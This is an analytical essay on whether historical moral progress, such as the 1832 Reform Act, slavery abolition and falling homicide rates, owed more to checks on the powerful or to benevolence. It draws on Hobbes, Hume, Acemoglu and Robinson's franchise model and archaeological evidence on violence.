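# Did moral progress depend on a balance of power or on benevolence?

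## The question, the terms and the tests

Over the past few centuries many societies have become less violent and have extended rights to people who used to have few or none, among them slaves, women and workers without property. Scholars explain the change in two main ways. Some think powerful people became kinder. Others think powerful people behaved better because police, voters, trading partners or rebels could make them worse off if they didn't.

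Both sides can point to Britain in the early 1830s. In June 1832 Parliament passed the Reform Act, which widened the right to vote. The historian Philip Salmon (2025), in *The 1832 Reform Act*, estimates that the Act added about 314,000 electors, raising the share of adult men who could vote from around 11 to 18 per cent. Fourteen months later the first Parliament elected under the new rules abolished slavery in the British West Indies.

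Fear of revolt is easy to find in the debate over the Reform Bill. In *Speech On The Reform Bill of 1832*, Thomas Babington Macaulay told the House of Commons that the bill was "our best security against a revolution", and that Parliament had to let in the people it could safely admit in order to keep out the rest. The debate over abolition shows the role of conscience just as readily. When Edward Stanley, the colonial secretary, introduced the government's plan to end slavery in May 1833, he called the public's determination to end it "less resistible, because founded in sincere religious feelings", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

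But fear played a part in abolition too. Around 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose against the planters in the winter of 1831 to 1832, and some in the Commons called for immediate emancipation to avoid more bloodshed (Baker, 2024, *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*). Parliament gave both reasons in the preamble of the law, where it described freeing the slaves as "just and expedient" (Irish Statute Book, *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833*).

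Did people with power treat others better mainly because they had come to care about them, or mainly because somebody could punish them for mistreating others?

### The terms

Moral progress here means less violence and the extension of rights and protections to people who lacked them. Philosophers often use the phrase differently. In *Moral Teleology*, Hanno Sauer applies it to any morally welcome social change, including a fall in infant mortality. He is arguing against Buchanan and Powell, who in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* reserve it for improvements that come about through people's moral capacities, such as their concepts, reasoning and emotions. They hesitate to count even the long decline in violence, because they think institutions brought it about by making it in people's interest to behave peacefully.

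Their definition would settle the question before anyone looked at the evidence, because if only a change of heart counts as progress, checks on the powerful cannot have produced any. Defining progress by its results leaves open what caused it. Sauer also gives the good reply that hardly anyone would call it progress if everyone came to find slavery abhorrent but the slaves stayed slaves. He adds that a society can improve either by adopting better values or by living up to the ones it already has. For example, a new police force may cut the murder rate in a town where everybody already thought murder was wrong.

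A check is anything that would leave a person worse off for harming others. Police, courts, elections, strikes, revolts and lost trade can all be checks. Leverage is narrower. It is a group's own ability to make the powerful worse off or to withhold something they need. Infants have no leverage, but the law against infanticide is a check on their parents. We still have to explain why the people who run the police and the courts protect infants.

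The power explanation is that the powerful showed restraint mainly because of checks on their power and the leverage of others. The benevolence explanation is that they did so mainly because they, or allies with influence over them, cared about the people affected.

The word "allies" matters here. Stanley told the Commons that no minister could venture to disregard the public's voice on slavery, so the public was a check on any minister with a seat to lose. But the enslaved people of Jamaica had no way to punish a shopkeeper in Leeds who ignored them. If the shopkeeper signed a petition out of pity or religious duty, and the minister gave way to keep his seat, the result counts as a product of benevolence under the definitions, because sympathy started the pressure. Some readers will find that too generous to benevolence, since the shopkeeper's pity would have had little effect in a country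 where ministers could ignore petitions.

### Four checks

Four kinds of check come up repeatedly in the debate. One is a state monopoly on force, under which the state reserves the use of force to itself and punishes private violence. If a man kills another in a tavern brawl, for example, the victim's brother leaves the killer to the courts because he would be hanged for taking revenge himself.

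Commerce can also restrain people, since a trading partner is worth more alive and solvent. If a port buys its grain from a city upriver, the port's rulers may despise the people there and still decide not to sack the city, because they will want grain again next year.

Mutual vulnerability restrains people from attacking each other even without a state or market. If two armed clans share a valley and either could burn the other's houses in a night, each holds back because the survivors would burn its houses in return.

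The last is the bargaining power that the governed have because rulers need things only their subjects can supply. A king at war needs his subjects to pay taxes and send their sons to fight. The subjects can demand a parliament in return, and the king cannot easily refuse.

These checks do not all restrain the same people. A state that disarms its subjects stops them from killing one another, but it also becomes far stronger than any of them, and then only something like their bargaining power will restrain it. Commerce and mutual vulnerability also need a rough balance of power to work as checks. If the port could easily seize the grain fields and work them with slaves, the trade would not protect anyone.

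Sauer opens his book with a more hopeful view, from an 1841 essay by Ralph Waldo Emerson. Emerson thought that any new evil would sooner or later meet with checks: "If the government is cruel, the governor's life is not safe." That has been true of many governors, but it depends on somebody being able to reach them, and nothing in Emerson's argument guarantees that.

### Why the choice may be a false one

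People who care about others still need power to help them, as the British abolitionists slowly learned. In 1823 the Commons resolved that the colonies should improve the condition of their slaves, with a view to eventually ending slavery. Stanley's speech in Hansard is largely a list of what followed. Every colony with its own legislature rejected the government's measures in 1824. In 1826 London sent the colonies eight draft bills, and no colony adopted any of them. Stanley was arguing for compulsion and had every reason to make the colonists look bad, but he did concede some progress on Sunday markets and on the slaves' physical condition. He could find no step towards freedom after ten years of sympathy and advice.

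The Reform Act then changed who sat in Parliament by removing most of the "rotten boroughs", constituencies with so few voters that a patron could in effect choose the member. Planters had used such seats to place their friends in Parliament. Baker reports that more than 200 of the members elected in 1832 had pledged to support immediate abolition. So a reform that Macaulay had defended as protection against revolution also helped people who wanted to free slaves four thousand miles away. Both power and benevolence seem to have contributed to the result.

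Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery in Maryland and became a leading American abolitionist, took a similar view. In *West India Emancipation*, a speech of August 1857, he allowed that the British government's motive was mainly philanthropic, but gave the rebels in the islands a share of the credit. He thought that ending slavery took both the abolitionists, who had shown that it was wrong, and the rebels, who had shown that it was "dangerous as well as wrong". But a year later, in *Freedom in the West Indies*, he praised emancipation as "a renunciation of profitable sin at great expense" and did not mention the Jamaican rising in his account of how it came about.

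In the 1857 speech, Douglass cited the rebels to answer a friend who objected that black Americans should stop celebrating what white people had done for them. In the 1858 speech, he wanted to shame the United States with the example of a nation that had given up slavery at its own cost. His testimony is valuable, but he was an advocate who chose his arguments to suit his purpose, so neither speech should be read as a measure of how much each cause mattered.

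Martin Luther King told the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the civil rights organisation he led, that people had wrongly treated love and power as opposites. He argued that power without love is reckless and love without power is sentimental (King, 1967, *Where do we go from here?*).

If moral progress required both a balance of power and benevolence, it makes little sense to ask how much credit each deserves, just as it makes little sense to ask how much of a fire is due to the match and how much to the wood. But we can still use evidence to investigate which of the two was missing before the change came, and what happens if one of them goes away.

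What caused a right to be granted may also differ from what keeps it in place. Political scientists treat these as separate problems. Thelen, in *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics*, contrasts research on how institutions sustain a stable arrangement with research on how they emerge. The sociologist James Mahoney, quoted in Understanding Society's *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), uses "path dependence" for histories in which a contingent event starts a pattern that could not have been predicted from earlier conditions and that then follows a largely fixed course.

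A right might therefore begin in sympathy and survive through leverage. By 1858, Douglass noted, men of colour in the West Indies had become jurors, judges and members of the colonial legislature. Whoever deserved the credit for freeing them, they now had some means of their own to resist a return to the old system. Sympathy can also develop after a change and help protect it. Sauer imagines factory farming ending because lab-grown meat has replaced it, although many people would happily have gone on eating the animals. He expects people would then become much less tolerant of animal suffering, which would make the change harder to reverse. The same could happen with a right that a frightened government conceded. Two generations later, the heirs of those who conceded it may think the right obvious and be ashamed that anyone ever withheld it.

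This limits what any single episode can prove. Even with evidence that elites gave way out of fear in 1832, we can infer little about what their great-grandchildren would do once the fear had gone.

### Four tests

Motives are hard to infer from speeches, so it is better to look for situations in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. The historical and experimental evidence bears on four such situations.

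*Do groups without leverage gain protection?* If moral progress depends mainly on checks and leverage, groups that can neither threaten nor bargain should get little protection, except as a by-product of somebody else's interests. Animals are the extreme case. Enforcing laws for their better treatment is expensive, and Buchanan and Powell argue in *The Limits of Evolutionary Explanation*, a chapter of their book, that strategic self-interest cannot explain why the public is willing to pay for it. That willingness looks like benevolence. But Sauer points out that the same societies, in which millions of people now take animal rights seriously, still treat pigs, chickens and cows horribly on an enormous scale. The test therefore has to measure how much protection a group received, as well as whether it received any.

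*Do rights follow shifts in leverage?* If the power explanation is right, a group should win rights soon after it becomes more dangerous or more useful, and risk losing them when it becomes less so. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution brought about voting reforms in Europe and Africa as well as in Britain. But timing can mislead, because a group that grows richer and better educated gains leverage and may also gain sympathy, as its members come to seem more like the people in charge.

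Some kinds of pressure are also hard to classify. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, found that petitions and public agitation mattered more than fear of urban violence in a crucial Commons vote on reform in March 1831. A petition can frighten a member of Parliament, persuade him, or inform him about his chances at the next election, and his vote doesn't show which of these happened.

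*Do the powerful make large sacrifices for others?* A sacrifice that brings the powerful no safety, votes or money in return is much harder to explain by power than kind words or reforms that ask little of them. When Britain abolished colonial slavery, it spent £20 million on compensation, which Baker puts at 40 per cent of government spending in 1833. The sum suggests that the British public cared. But all of the money went to the slave owners and none to the people they had enslaved, which is a fair indication of who could still bargain. The test therefore also requires knowing, in each case, who bore the loss and what they would have faced if they had refused.

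*What do people do when a check is removed?* This is the most direct of the four tests. Removing the consequences should change people's behaviour much more if fear was restraining them than if they cared about others. But history seldom removes a check without changing other things too. Police forces tend to collapse during wars and famines, and Buchanan and Powell regard concern for outsiders as a "luxury good" that is likely to be widespread and stable only in favourable conditions. On their view, hardship could weaken that concern even where the police kept working. Habit can mislead in the opposite direction, because people who grew up under a check may keep behaving for years as though it were still there. Experimenters can remove a check in a laboratory while holding everything else constant, but usually with only small sums of money at stake.

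All four checks work only on people who need others or whom others can hurt. Advanced AI might help some people escape them all. If restraint came mainly from checks, anyone who escaped them would lose the main reason to treat others decently, but if it came mainly from care, much of it might survive.

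## Why the powerful would restrain themselves: the main theories

The idea that the powerful restrain themselves only out of fear is at least as old as Thucydides. In 416 BC an Athenian fleet landed on Melos, a small island that had tried to stay out of Athens' war with Sparta. Thucydides presents the talks that followed as a dialogue in the fifth book of his history of the war. The Athenian envoys refuse to discuss justice, which they think matters only between equals in power. Otherwise, they say, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must" (Richard Crawley's translation).

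The Melians spend most of the dialogue looking for something that would restrain Athens. They argue that Athens may lose a war one day and will then want others to respect a custom of fair dealing, that attacking one neutral city will frighten the others into joining the enemy, and that Sparta is bound to help its colony. The Athenians answer each argument. Sparta did not come, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men they had captured and sold the women and children as slaves.

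Twelve years later Athens lost the war. Xenophon reports in his *Hellenica* that the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians, and that Corinth and Thebes pressed for the city's destruction. The Spartans refused, saying they would not enslave a city that had served Greece so well against Persia. They may have been sincere, though Athens was also useful to them as a counterweight to Thebes.

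### Justice among rough equals

Thomas Hobbes, who published an English translation of Thucydides in 1629, built a political theory on the fear that the Athenians at Melos lacked. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that people are equal in the way that matters, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. Nobody can feel safe for long, so everybody has a reason to accept peace on equal terms. But promises alone will not keep the peace, since "the bonds of words are too weak to bridle men's ambition", so people need a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who breaks a promise.

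In a later chapter, Hobbes accepts that a man who escaped this equality by having irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everyone else at his own discretion. Hobbes was explaining God's authority over human beings, but the argument applies to any being that is strong enough. Hobbes expects human sovereigns to restrain themselves largely because they need their subjects. A king cannot be rich or secure if his subjects are too poor and divided to fight his enemies, but this protects the weak only as long as he needs them.

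David Hume put the case of the powerless more directly in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently. But justice would not restrain us, and they could hold no property or rights against us, so they would have to rely on our compassion alone.

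Hume's first real example was animals, to whom he thought humans plainly stand in this relation. Europeans had imagined that they stood in it to the native peoples of the Americas, and had thrown off all restraints "of justice, and even of humanity". The phrase "even of humanity" suggests that Hume did not expect humane feeling to hold up well once people stopped seeing others as equals. Men acting together are strong enough to enslave women, he wrote, but women's charm usually breaks up the male alliance and wins women a share of the same rights. That was optimistic for 1751, when an English wife could own very little in her own name.

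In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from a bargain among self-interested people. He argues that a person does better if he is disposed to keep agreements with others who keep theirs, because people can often tell whom to trust and they leave cheats out of profitable ventures. The terms of the bargain depend on what each person gives up. If you could have gained at most £100 from working together and you settle for £60, you have conceded 40 per cent of your possible gain. Gauthier thinks rational bargainers choose the deal in which the largest percentage anyone concedes is as small as possible.

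He does not let people improve their starting position by force. One of his reasons comes from a story about masters who free their slaves in return for continued service, expecting this to be cheaper than whips and guards. Once the coercion ends, the former slaves have no reason to keep to terms they accepted only because of it.

Gauthier's theory protects the weak only if they can offer something. Animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Allen Buchanan objected to this kind of theory in the 1990s, well before his work with Powell. He pointed out that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how others have arranged the work. A man who cannot read may be useful in a farming village but have nothing to offer in an economy based on office work. On Gauthier's view, he would lose his claim to justice because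 other people had changed the kind of work they do.

Hume and Gauthier were writing about what justice requires, and a person can accept either theory and still be kind to animals. But if people in practice restrained themselves only as far as justice requires under these theories, a group's rights would depend on its leverage, unless Hume's "laws of humanity" restrained people more than his American example suggests.

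### Concern for people who cannot repay it

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that concern can spread well beyond the people who might return it. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he argues that evolution favoured some altruism towards relatives and towards neighbours likely to help in return, and that reasoning then extended it. A man who wants his group to take his side in a quarrel has to give reasons that the others could accept, and such reasons usually cover more cases than he had in mind. If my pain matters because it hurts, then so does a foreigner's or a pig's. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it may go further than they intended.

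If Singer is right, protection for the weak should grow as more people follow the arguments through, whether or not the weak gain any leverage. But his account starts with someone who must justify himself to people whose support he needs, and a ruler who needs nobody's support might never have to do that. Singer could answer that people keep the habit of reasoning even when nobody challenges them, and plenty of readers have changed their minds alone with a book. It is much less certain that they would also give up a fortune because of what they read.

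Buchanan and Powell base their view that concern for outsiders is a luxury on an account of how morality evolved. They argue that evolution left human beings with a flexible moral capacity that responds to signs of danger, rather than a fixed and narrow tribal morality. Where strangers brought disease or raided for food, shunning them was an advantage, and people who detect similar signs today still tend to turn hostile. Where such signs are missing, people can safely adopt an inclusive morality, which gives standing to foreigners and even to animals. Some species of water flea show the same sort of flexibility, growing a spiny helmet only when the water carries chemical traces of a predator.

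On this account, the weak should do best in rich, healthy and peaceful societies. Their position would also be fragile, because people can react to dangers that are not real. A demagogue who persuades people that a minority spreads disease or plans an attack could undo generations of progress, even if the minority's behaviour and power had not changed.

Hobbes's theory and Buchanan and Powell's therefore lead us to expect nearly opposite behaviour from people who become completely secure. In Hobbes's theory, these people lose their main reason for restraint. In Buchanan and Powell's, they also lose the main trigger for hostility towards outsiders, and might become more generous. But fear is only one motive for mistreating people. The merchants who ran the Atlantic slave trade did it for money, not to defend themselves against African raids, and safety does not weaken that motive.

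Sauer locates moral progress in institutions and doubts that it happens mainly in people's minds. He treats the expanding circle as one type of progress among many, often a by-product of other gains. For instance, as societies grow, they let more people share in the benefits of cooperation, and prejudice against outsiders falls as a result. The wider sympathies that Singer describes could then be real but have come after these other gains.

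### The vote as a promise that rulers cannot break

Hobbes explains why a frightened ruler would make concessions, but not why he would give power away when he could pay the crowd to go home. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, offered an answer that has shaped the power explanation ever since. Rich men in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer men, who could then tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich did so because nobody would have believed a promise of money instead.

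Their model has two groups, a poor majority and a rich elite that holds power at the start. Everyone owns some capital, and each unit yields A in the market or a smaller amount B at home, where it cannot be taxed. Everyone pays the same tax rate and receives an equal share of the revenue, so a tax moves income from rich to poor. The rate cannot go above (A − B)/A, because people would then take their capital out of the market.

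In each period, which we can think of as a year, there is a probability q that the poor are able to revolt. A revolt always succeeds. It destroys part of the country's capital, gives the rest to the poor and leaves the rich with nothing. The year then runs as follows:

1. Everyone sees whether a revolt is possible.
2. The elite either extends the vote or keeps power and sets the tax.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and do not revolt, they set the tax themselves.

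When the poor cannot threaten a revolt, the elite sets the tax at zero because nobody can punish it. So if the elite responds to a threat of revolt by promising to share its income from now on, the poor expect it to break the promise once the danger has passed. Economists call this a commitment problem. The poor must therefore compare what a revolt would bring with a payment that will probably stop next year.

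Suppose that A is 1 and B is 0.7, which makes the highest possible tax 30 per cent. The poor are 80 per cent of the population (λ) and have 0.5 units of capital each (h). The rich have 3 units each, so the average is 1 (H). If the poor revolted, 48 per cent of the economy would survive (μ). People value income a year from now at 0.9 of income today (the discount factor, β), so a steady income for life is worth ten times its yearly amount. The table uses the symbols in brackets.

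| Outcome | Lifetime value to a poor person | In the example | To a rich person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | Ah / (1 − β) | 5.0 | 30 |
| Revolt | μAH / λ(1 − β) | 6.0 | 0 |
| Democracy | [Bh + (A − B)H] / (1 − β) | 6.5 | 24 |
| Highest tax, but only in years of threat | [Bh + (A − B)H − β(1 − q)(A − B)(H − h)] / (1 − β) | 5.15 + 1.35q | 29.4 − 5.4q |

In the last row, a poor person gets 5.0 from his own capital over a lifetime. At the highest tax he also gains 0.15 this year, because he pays 0.15 and receives 0.30. The same gain in every future year would add another 1.35 after discounting, but he will get it only in the fraction q of years when a revolt is possible.

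If the poor can threaten revolt in about one year out of five (q = 0.2), temporary redistribution is worth 5.42 to them. They can get 6.0 by revolting, so they revolt unless the elite gives them the vote. If they can threaten revolt in four years out of five (q = 0.8), temporary redistribution is worth 6.23, so they don't revolt. Redistribution and revolt are worth the same to them when q is about 0.63.

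The example also shows how much the elite loses when the poor don't believe its promises. A permanent annual tax of 20 per cent would leave the poor exactly as well off as a revolt would, and would give each rich person a lifetime value of 26, compared with 24 under democracy. The elite would therefore rather promise the tax than accept democracy, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise once the threat of revolt has passed.

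The model therefore implies, surprisingly, that a frequent threat of revolt makes the poor less likely to get the vote. The elite can buy off a well-organised and permanently dangerous working class with money, because both sides know that the threat will return next year and the elite will have to pay again. The poor who get the vote are the ones who seldom have a chance to revolt and cannot count on another one soon.

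Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany's rulers answered unrest with social insurance in the late nineteenth century, while Britain and France extended the vote, even though Germany had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe. Germany is an imperfect fit, because after 1870 every German man over 25 could vote for the imperial parliament. Acemoglu and Robinson discount that vote because, they argue, landlords controlled it in the countryside and the parliament could not appoint ministers. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) also interprets social insurance differently, as a commitment in its own right. A pension that the law guarantees and millions of people have come to expect may be nearly as hard to take back as a vote.

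Acemoglu and Robinson's argument applies to extensions of the vote that redistribute money between classes. They accept that British women gained the vote mostly because attitudes to women had changed. They see no conflict with their theory, because women's suffrage had no major consequences for redistribution from rich to poor. Their account therefore leaves room for benevolence when a reform takes fairly little from the rich.

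### What the correction changed

*Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) revisits the original Proposition 1 eighteen years later. The proposition had set too sharp a cutoff, holding that whenever threats were rarer than the threshold, the elite was certain to respond to the next one by extending the vote.

The poor look ahead, which creates a problem. Suppose the same example has a threat every other year (q = 0.5). If everyone expects the elite to extend the vote at the next threat, the poor can accept a single payment now and wait for democracy. This is worth about 6.4 to them, more than a revolt, so the elite can keep its power by paying this time and has no reason to extend the vote. But if the poor expect never to get the vote, the payments are worth only about 5.8 to them and the poor revolt, so neither expectation can be stable.

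Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, works out the full pattern for a close variant of the model. When threats of revolt are rare, the rich extend the vote at the first one. When threats are frequent, the rich redistribute for as long as each one lasts. At intermediate frequencies, they randomise between extending the vote and offering the largest payment they can, and the poor sometimes respond to that offer by revolting.

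In the worked example, this middle range runs from a q of about 0.145 to about 0.63. The probability that a given threat leads the elite to extend the vote falls from 1 at the bottom of the range to 0 at the top, and is about one in three at q = 0.3. More frequent threats still make reform less likely. But the elite is now certain to extend the vote only if threats come less than about once in seven years, whereas under the original proposition it was certain to do so if they came in fewer than five years out of eight.

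A government seems unlikely to decide at random whether to democratize. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2020) responds to the correction by treating reform as a matter of degree. An elite that can give away some of its power has less need to gamble between giving up all of it and none, since it can look for the smallest share that persuades people not to revolt.

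That is also closer to how reform happened. Acemoglu and Robinson note that in their model, extending the vote works as a commitment only if the poor become the majority of voters. The Act of 1832 left them far short of a majority. The simple version of the model therefore does not cover the reform most often used to illustrate it, although they say that adding a middle class would allow for gradual extensions.

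Osborne raises a separate doubt about how much the commitment problem explains. He lets the rich bind themselves before any threat has appeared, and finds that they would decline if threats were rare enough. In the worked example with q = 0.1, a rich person in a quiet year can expect about 27 from keeping everything until a threat appears and then conceding democracy, but only about 26 from sharing some income every year to avoid that concession. The elite's problem is thus partly one of timing, because it wants to make a binding promise only after it has enjoyed the quiet years and a threat has appeared.

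### If the elite can take the vote back

Acemoglu and Robinson's whole argument depends on the assumption that nobody can withdraw voting rights after granting them. If the elite could withdraw them as soon as protests ended, the rights would be worth no more to the poor than a temporary payment, and would fail to prevent a revolt whenever such a payment would.

Even a modest risk that the elite will take back the vote can make poor people prefer a revolt. In the worked example, a poor person would prefer one if each year of democracy carried more than a one in eighteen chance that the elite would take the vote back for good, with no redistribution afterwards.

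Acemoglu and Robinson defend the assumption in a footnote, where they acknowledge that coups happen but argue that once people have voting rights and have formed parties, excluding them again becomes fairly difficult. France, one of their own historical cases, is a counterexample. It introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year. Harford (2006), in *Review of Daron Acemoglu and James A. Robinson's Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, contrasts Britain, where every reform went in the same direction, with Argentina, where something like universal male suffrage arrived in 1916 and democracy then "flickered on and off" for the rest of the century. When Osborne lets the rich stage coups in his version of the model, democracy similarly alternates with rule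 by the rich if a coup does little enough damage.

The vote is better than a payment because it still gives the poor power in years when they cannot revolt. But in those same years the elite could abolish the vote without provoking a revolt, so something other than the original threat has to protect it.

Parties and trade unions are one possibility, since people can use the vote to build organisations that make them harder to ignore. Another comes from a part of Osborne's book that drops the assumption that the poor act as one. Instead, each citizen wants to join a rebellion only if enough others do, and nobody can see clearly how much the ruler spends on the public and how much he keeps. He can therefore take more from people gradually, without any single event that would prompt them to rebel together. But everyone can see whether he has called an election, so citizens can coordinate a rebellion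 if he doesn't. This may be why a government that would never dare to cancel an election can let schools and hospitals decay for years.

Both of these protections are forms of leverage, and they would fail a group that lost its power permanently rather than temporarily. Conviction might still protect that group if the old elite's heirs had come to believe in the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson's model excludes this possibility because nobody in it ever comes to care about anybody else.

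### Elites with something to gain

As part of their evidence that fear drove reform, Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who carried the 1832 Act, as saying that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, checked the record and found that they had combined remarks from two occasions. He also argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a sweeping change in the electoral system, including universal suffrage, not an armed rising. Grey was still trying to satisfy public demand before it grew, so Osborne's criticism weakens the quotation as evidence more than it weakens the theory. But it suggests that an elite can have reasons for reform other than fear for its life.

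Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue in *Why did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that a wider vote can benefit most of the elite even if nobody is threatening to revolt, because it changes how politicians compete. A candidate can win a small electorate by handing out jobs and favours, but as the electorate grows these become too thinly spread, and promising something everyone can use works better.

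Suppose a town has 100 voters, all rich, and a budget of £1,000. A sewer would use up the budget and be worth £12 to each resident. A candidate who promises the sewer will lose to one who promises to divide the money among 51 voters, since they would get nearly £20 each. The other 49 would get nothing, so the average voter would get £10. If the town gives the vote to 100 poorer residents, a candidate needs 101 supporters to win and can offer them less than £10 each, so the sewer wins. The rich voters now get £12 each, more than their previous average of £10. They therefore have good reason to want the reform, as long as none of them can be sure of being among the favoured 51.

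Lizzeri and Persico apply this to nineteenth-century Britain, where crowded, filthy cities made clean water and drains much more valuable and patronage declined as the electorate grew. In their account, the poor gain the vote because there are enough of them to make bribery expensive, not because anyone fears or pities them.

Other models also explain restraint without a threat from below. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2015) describes elites who adopt elections to share power among themselves, with no redistribution and no danger of rebellion. Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, considers an elite that is tempted to seize what other people build, so they invest little. If the elite extends secure property rights to some of them, spending on public goods becomes more attractive to it than seizure, and even people without the new rights can invest more safely. The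 elite can do this without giving up control of the government.

These models fit neither the power explanation nor the benevolence explanation very well, because the excluded group doesn't have to threaten anyone and nobody has to care about it. If Lizzeri and Persico are right, reform should come when the elite badly wants something that only a less corrupt government will provide, and a wave of riots should make little difference. The weak would benefit from reform where they share the elite's needs, but much less where the elite can meet those needs privately, for example with its own water supply.

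## Violence from forager bands to modern states

Among hunter-gatherers, the weak sometimes join together to kill the strong, as Hobbes thought they could. In *The moral consequences of social selection* (2014), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed accounts of 50 mobile hunter-gatherer societies, chosen because they live much as most people probably did before farming. In 24 of them, observers reported that a group had put one of its own members to death.

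Of the 45 reports, 21 concerned people who had intimidated the group, and only two concerned theft or cheating over meat. Boehm concludes that bullying is the main capital crime among foragers. But his category is broad, since 11 of the 21 reports concerned malicious sorcery and only three concerned acting as a tyrant. Some of the supposed sorcerers may have terrified everyone, while others may just have been unpopular.

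In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), Boehm describes societies in which followers dominate their leaders and kill them as a last resort. They can get rid of a leader fairly easily because he has no bodyguards or police. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief for making his own deals with outsiders. In *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, Boehm argues that humans are as inclined to hierarchy as other apes, but that hunting weapons made men more equal. A weaker man with a spear could kill a stronger one from a distance, so rebellion became much safer.

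*Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) analysed 666 passages about four African hunter-gatherer groups. In the three groups that lived mostly from day to day, people formed coalitions against anyone who acted superior. The fourth invested more in future food supplies, which people could own, and had fewer ways of keeping its members equal. People who felt bullied could also leave and join another band, which limited a bully's power.

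This equality was mainly between adult men, who had the weapons. It may also have been less common in the past than Boehm supposes. Critics such as Singh and Glowacki argue that many foragers before farming were settled and had clear ranks.

Boehm also thinks these checks changed human nature. If groups killed or shunned bullies for thousands of generations, people with more self-control would have left more descendants, and fear of the group would have turned partly into shame and conscience. Benevolence would then be partly the product of an ancient balance of power, and might survive without that balance. This account is speculative, and the conscience Boehm describes also leads people to cheat a little when they would benefit.

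### Violent death before states

Equality did not make these bands peaceful. They had no courts, so people had to settle serious quarrels themselves. The psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the best-known argument that violence has declined, estimated that violence caused about 15 per cent of deaths in prehistoric small-scale societies. In *Pinker's List* (2013), Ferguson accused Pinker of exaggerating. According to the summary in *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence*, Ferguson argued that some of Pinker's cases were duplicates and others rested on a single violent death.

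Thomson and Halstead's *Violence Before Agriculture* estimates a rate of about 100 violent deaths a year per 100,000 people, roughly a quarter of what Pinker's figures imply. The new estimate, which Pinker reviewed, excludes farmers and any hunter-gatherers whom anthropologists consider a poor guide to life before farming. The Ache of Paraguay, for example, had supplied one of Pinker's highest figures, but *The prehistoric psychopath*, a shorter account of the research in Works in Progress, points out that loggers with guns had killed most of the Ache who died violently. Rates ranged from 6.6 among the Hadza of Tanzania to 330 among the Murngin of Australia.

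That average is at least 13 times the world's rate between 2000 and 2019, but only about one and a half times the rate for the whole twentieth century, including the world wars. Modern medicine also saves many people who would once have died of their wounds. After allowing for this, Thomson and Halstead think it is not obvious that hunter-gatherers were more violent than people in the twentieth century. They also call the evidence very unreliable. Only 154 of the 13,732 skeletons in their sample are more than 14,000 years old. Scholars still disagree about how common war was among foragers, and *Robust evidence that mobile hunter-gatherers participated in war* (Glowacki, 2025) is a reply to an article published the same year.

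Thomson and Halstead find that farming made violence considerably worse, probably because farmers had food stores worth raiding and homes they could not easily abandon. The first states may therefore have reduced a danger that farming had created. Baten, Benati and Soltysiak looked for head injuries and weapon wounds on more than 3,500 skeletons from the ancient Middle East. Violence peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BC, fell over the next 1,800 years as states formed in the region, and then rose again. *Research finds dramatic increase in cranial traumas* (2023), a summary of the study, connects the later rise with the collapse of many advanced civilisations around 1200 BC. That fits well with Hobbes's view that strong rulers keep the peace, but a 300-year climate disaster struck at the same time, and hunger may lead people to fight even under a strong ruler.

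Death rates are also hard to compare between societies of different sizes. A band of 30 that loses three people in a raid has lost a tenth of its members, and a country of 60 million would have to lose six million people to match that rate. Oka and colleagues, quoted in Vridar's *Challenging Steven Pinker's Better Angels View of Human Nature* (2019), argue that large societies may have lower death rates simply because they cannot send such a large share of their people to fight, in which case neither fear nor kindness would explain the difference.

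### Homicide in Europe since the Middle Ages

Historians can trace homicide in Europe over about seven centuries through court and coroners' records. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) combined some 390 local estimates with national statistics. Its European average falls from 41 killings a year per 100,000 people in the fifteenth century to 11 in the seventeenth, 3.2 in the eighteenth and 1.4 in the twentieth. The fall began much earlier in some places than in others.

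| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th century | 23 | 47 | – | 56* |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 73* |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | 6* | 24 | 32* |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 12* |
| 1825–1849 | 1.7 | – | 1.4 | 15 |
| 1900–1924 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

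*Killings a year per 100,000 people. An asterisk marks a figure based on fewer than five estimates.*

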